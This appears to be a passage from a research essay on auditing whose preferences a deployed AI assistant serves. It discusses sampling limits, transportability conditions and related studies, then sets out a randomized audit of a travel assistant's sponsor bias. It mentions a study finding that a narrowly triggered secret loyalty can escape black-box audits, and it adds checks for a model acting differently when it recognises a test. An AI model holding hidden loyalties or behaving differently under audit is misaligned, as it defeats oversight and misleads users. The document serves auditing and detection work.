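Σ (share of real conversations in condition c) × (effect in condition c).

An experiment doesn't measure effects under conditions it never creates. Suppose a tester covers conditions that make up 98% of real conversations and leaves out flights booked for a funeral, which make up the other 2%. The effect in those conversations could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the overall average is uncertain by 2 points in either direction. That is a small error in the average, but the test wouldn't show how the assistant treats bereaved users.

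Randomly sampling real conversations helps a tester rule out common behaviours but can easily miss rare ones. If a tester examines 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of some behaviour, its rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% limit is about 3/300). But if the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing a case. The 1% limit doesn't apply to real use if the tester invented the conversations. A loyalty that is active only in rare conditions is therefore hard to find for a tester who doesn't know the beneficiary, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports.

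*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives two conditions for carrying a result from one setting to another. The first, overlap, is that anything that can occur in the new setting must have some chance of occurring in the old one. The second is that the full set of relevant variables must relate to the outcome in the same way in both settings. Some of those variables may lie outside the text, such as the characteristics of the people who wrote it.

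The second condition is easier to meet for a frozen model's answers than for people's opinions of them. If the model receives the same text in a test and in real use, including the system prompt and any memories, the probability of each answer is the same. But one person who sends that text may get the answer they wanted while another does not. To show that a system serves people, a tester therefore has to know about the people as well as the text.

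### The closest studies

Nobody seems to have published a full mediation analysis of the path from a named group's preferences to a deployed AI system's behaviour, but some recent studies analyse part of it.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) defines natural and interventional effects for AI-driven credit decisions. The exposure is the applicant's race and the outcome is whether the lender refuses credit. Such an analysis could show how much of a racial gap in refusals occurs through the chosen mediators. But race is not a preference, so the analysis wouldn't show whether the system carries out what the lender, the developer or anyone else wants.

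*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines the internal states of Gemma 3 27B as it chose between answering a question and abstaining. The researchers altered those states to make the model more confident, which made it abstain less. They attribute 67.1% of the total effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the possible answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. These shares come from multiplying coefficients in a logistic model, which can give misleading proportions. They leave under 7% of the total for the direct effect, yet that effect is −0.32, compared with −0.55 and −0.22 for the two indirect effects. The researchers acknowledge that the parts don't add up exactly. The study is a useful example of what access to the weights allows, but it doesn't involve any person's preferences.

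*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the AI system as the cause and estimates its effect on students. The tutor had an overall effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, almost all of which the paper attributes to greater engagement, measured by students' total time and number of attempts. Keen students may both practise more and learn more from each hour, so the paper adds a sensitivity analysis for such confounders. An audit of whom a system serves should include a similar check.

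### A feasible audit

An outsider who controls only the system prompt can run the following audit of a travel assistant. It holds the developer's and raters' influence fixed and measures how far the assistant follows travellers and operators.

1. *People.* The auditor recruits 200 travellers and 80 people who write system prompts for businesses. The audit concerns the travellers' preferences about price and journey time, and the operator's interest in selling a sponsor's flights.

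2. *Exposures.* A coin toss decides whether each traveller earns more for a cheap flight or for a short journey, and the traveller then writes a request. Each prompt writer drafts a prompt for a travel site. The auditor then offers a random half of the writers a commission on one airline's flights, and all 80 revise their drafts. The airline's flight is sometimes the cheapest and sometimes not, so that favouring the sponsor can't be confused with favouring expensive flights.

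3. *Mediator.* The assistant first picks a shortlist of five flights from thirty and then recommends one of them. The operator's interest could influence either step. For each writer and request, the auditor saves the shortlists that the draft and the revised prompt produce. The auditor then runs the second step with all four combinations of prompt and shortlist. These runs give the natural effects of changing the prompt, through the shortlist and otherwise, without assuming cross-world independence. Subtracting the average change among writers with no commission removes the changes that people make whenever they revise.

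4. *Outcomes.* For operators, the outcome is whether the assistant recommends the sponsor's flight. For travellers, it is what the recommended flight would pay them. The price group's serving score is the average payment from flights recommended in reply to their own requests, minus what the same travellers would have earned from the flights recommended to the other group.

5. *Sample.* Each writer's two prompts are paired with 50 requests, which takes 8,000 shortlists and 16,000 recommendations. The number of people limits the precision more than the number of runs does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, a study needs about 16σ²/δ² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation between people. If σ is 0.3 for the writers, 40 in each group are enough to detect a difference of 19 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ is at most 0.5, so 100 travellers in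 each group can detect 20 points. Detecting a 5-point favour to the sponsor would take 576 writers in each group.

6. *Sensitivity check.* The auditor runs everything in random order and repeats 100 fixed conversations at the start and end to look for updates. To check for test recognition, a random third of the conversations state the audit's true purpose, a third state a false one and the rest state none. If the sponsor's effect differs widely between them, the auditor should report the range instead of one number.

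The auditor also needs to allow for differences between the test and real use. In a simple case, the bound from Lin and colleagues limits the resulting error to the product of two numbers. The first is how much an unrecorded characteristic, such as the urgency of the trip, typically changes the effect. The second is the typical percentage difference between its frequency in real use and its frequency in the test. Suppose the commission raises sponsored recommendations by 30 points in the audit. If urgency typically changes that effect by 20 points, and its frequency differs by 50%, the error is at most 20 × 0.50 = 10 points, so the effect in real use is at least 20 points. With the same difference in frequency, urgency would have to change the effect by 60 points to reduce it to zero. This calculation covers only situations that had some chance of appearing in the audit.

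7. *The live product.* Finally, the auditor sends the travellers' requests to a real travel site from new accounts. This measures how far the site's own assistant responds to what travellers want, whatever its hidden prompt contains. If the response is much weaker than in the audit with the same flights and model, something the operator added is probably limiting it. The auditor would need to see the operator's prompt and any fine-tuned model to find out what.
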